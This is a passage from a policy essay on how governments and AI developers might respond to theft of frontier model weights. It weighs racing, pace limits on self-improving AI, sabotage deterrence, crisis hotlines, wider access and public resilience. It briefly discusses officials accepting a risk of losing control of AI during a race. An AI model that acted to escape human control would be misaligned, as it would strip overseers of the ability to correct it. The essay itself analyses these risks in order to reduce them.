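Handing over research is probably the most dangerous of these, because it would bring the largest gain in speed. The leader in *AI 2027* faces much the same choice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a 10% or greater chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

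*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses the Cuban missile crisis to show how a lack of time affects such decisions. If events had moved ten times as fast, the crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

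### Speeding up

The simplest response to a theft is to speed up development. If a hostile state has the system and will use it whatever anyone else does, a developer that slows down may only ensure that the state wins. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this view as treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The paper rejects the view, partly because racing makes the other side more likely to race, so a government that thinks it is responding to its rival's speed may be causing it.

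Another objection to hurrying after a theft is that the thief may be able to steal the next model too, in which case the owner's extra speed also benefits the thief. Hurrying makes a second theft more likely because, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out, security measures are harder to put in place in a rush. An owner that wants to keep a lead should probably secure its systems first, even if that delays it by several weeks.

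### Agreed limits on pace

Developers could also agree to slow down together. Amodei's September essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) adds an outline for legislation, including a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. For a period after finishing a new frontier model, a company would be barred from using it to make future models more capable. Amodei still opposes a pause, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

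The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days but that Anthropic adopted 14 days, which it may lengthen later. Anthropic acted alone in this, although it has declined to promise SL4 security without the rest of the industry. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from its most dangerous stage. Waits of 14 days would then total 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, about the lower end of the year or two that Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter in both cases because older models could continue the research.

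OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal, also on 30 November. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. This would tie the pace of development to evidence of safety, unlike a waiting period, which ends whether or not anyone has made progress. But the proposal requires a measure of AI ability that every company accepts.

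Critics also doubt that the companies should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's "race to the top" on safety is still a race to superintelligence and encourages others to race. But he agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

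A theft could undermine an agreement among American companies to hold back their best models. The agreement would not restrict a foreign thief, and the companies would be under great pressure to abandon it once they thought their lead had gone. If the agreement made developers wait before using a new model for AI research, it could even help a thief, who could steal the model on the day its training finished and use it at once while its owner was still waiting. Developers that agree to hold back their best models therefore need stronger security than developers that don't.

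### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter each other from trying to dominate through AI, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction" by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one state rushed to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. A state that expected to lose its data centres would have little to gain from rushing, with or without a stolen model.

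A threat of sabotage could restrain a thief who ignores agreements, but it works only if each side can see what the other is doing, and a theft makes that harder. Training a leading model from scratch takes so much computing that satellites and spies may notice. A thief skips that stage and can start research in data centres that look the same as before.

Sabotage also makes false alarms much more dangerous. A developer that shortens its testing because of a mistaken alarm can return to its normal schedule, but a government that bombs a data centre cannot undo the attack, and the other side may retaliate. Covert cyberattacks carry less risk of war, but the target can repair its systems and may suspect the attacker of every later accident.

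### Hotlines and prepared plans

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House announced the agreement, and *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Beijing did not immediately comment.

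Such a channel would help most with false alarms and accidents. A government could explain that it had isolated its data centres because of a break-in and was not preparing an attack. The channel would help less with a real theft, because a state that had stolen an AI system would deny it. The victim might also be unwilling to show its evidence, because doing so could reveal how it detects spies.

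Governments can do much to prepare. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular drills, emergency plans with clear triggers, and a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends that any government-run AI project have a group that tracks rivals' progress and keeps a detailed plan for responding to a theft of weights. She also recommends rules for when the project must pause. As a precedent for fast warnings, she cites an American system for urgent intelligence, set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for a report to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

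A plan written before a crisis could specify how sure officials must be before they retaliate, and which safety tests a developer may never skip. Leaders could still ignore it, but they would have to explain why. Drills and hotlines are also cheap compared with the other responses, and nobody has to agree on how fast AI will progress before setting them up.

A longer-term bargain might reduce the reason to steal. *The IAEA Solution* analyses pacts in which a lagging country agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leading country shares other discoveries in return. The leading country would have to trust the other to keep its promise, which would be difficult soon after a theft.

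### Wider access

Strict security leaves a few people in control of a powerful system, and the most ambitious plans would put the whole project under a government. If the system could automate most research, those people might gain power that no one else could check.

For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties, both within and across countries, to keep their access to frontier AI. Access could also reduce the fear that drives a race, because a government that can use its rival's best model knows roughly how capable that model is and doesn't have to assume the worst.

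However, the rival might be holding back a better model, and it could hardly prove otherwise. Wide access also gives more people the chance to misuse the system. Both problems are worse if access means handing out the weights. A service that the developer monitors is safer, but the developer can still switch it off and so keeps much of the power that wider access is meant to limit.

### Stronger public defences

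In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further. They favor resilience, or making society better able to withstand the misuse of AI, over policies that deny people the technology. They think denial is hard to enforce as knowledge spreads and training becomes cheaper, and that it concentrates AI in a few companies and leaves everyone else unprepared when denial fails.

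The evidence on LLaMA, distillation and open-weight models supports the view that it is hard to keep AI capabilities from others. Repairing a hospital's software protects it equally against a thief, a customer who has got around the safeguards and someone with a downloaded model, even if nobody has noticed a theft. Good defences might also make developers less likely to hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity measures how bad it is when a rival wins. If a rival's AI can do less damage, enmity is lower, and the leader takes more precautions with the same lead.

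Resilience has two weaknesses as a replacement for security. First, some attacks are much easier to carry out than to defend against. A new pathogen, for example, could spread around the world before anyone had a vaccine. Second, defences take time to build. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. But if automated research produces new dangers within months, hospitals and power companies will not be ready, and preventing a theft may be the only way to give them time to prepare.
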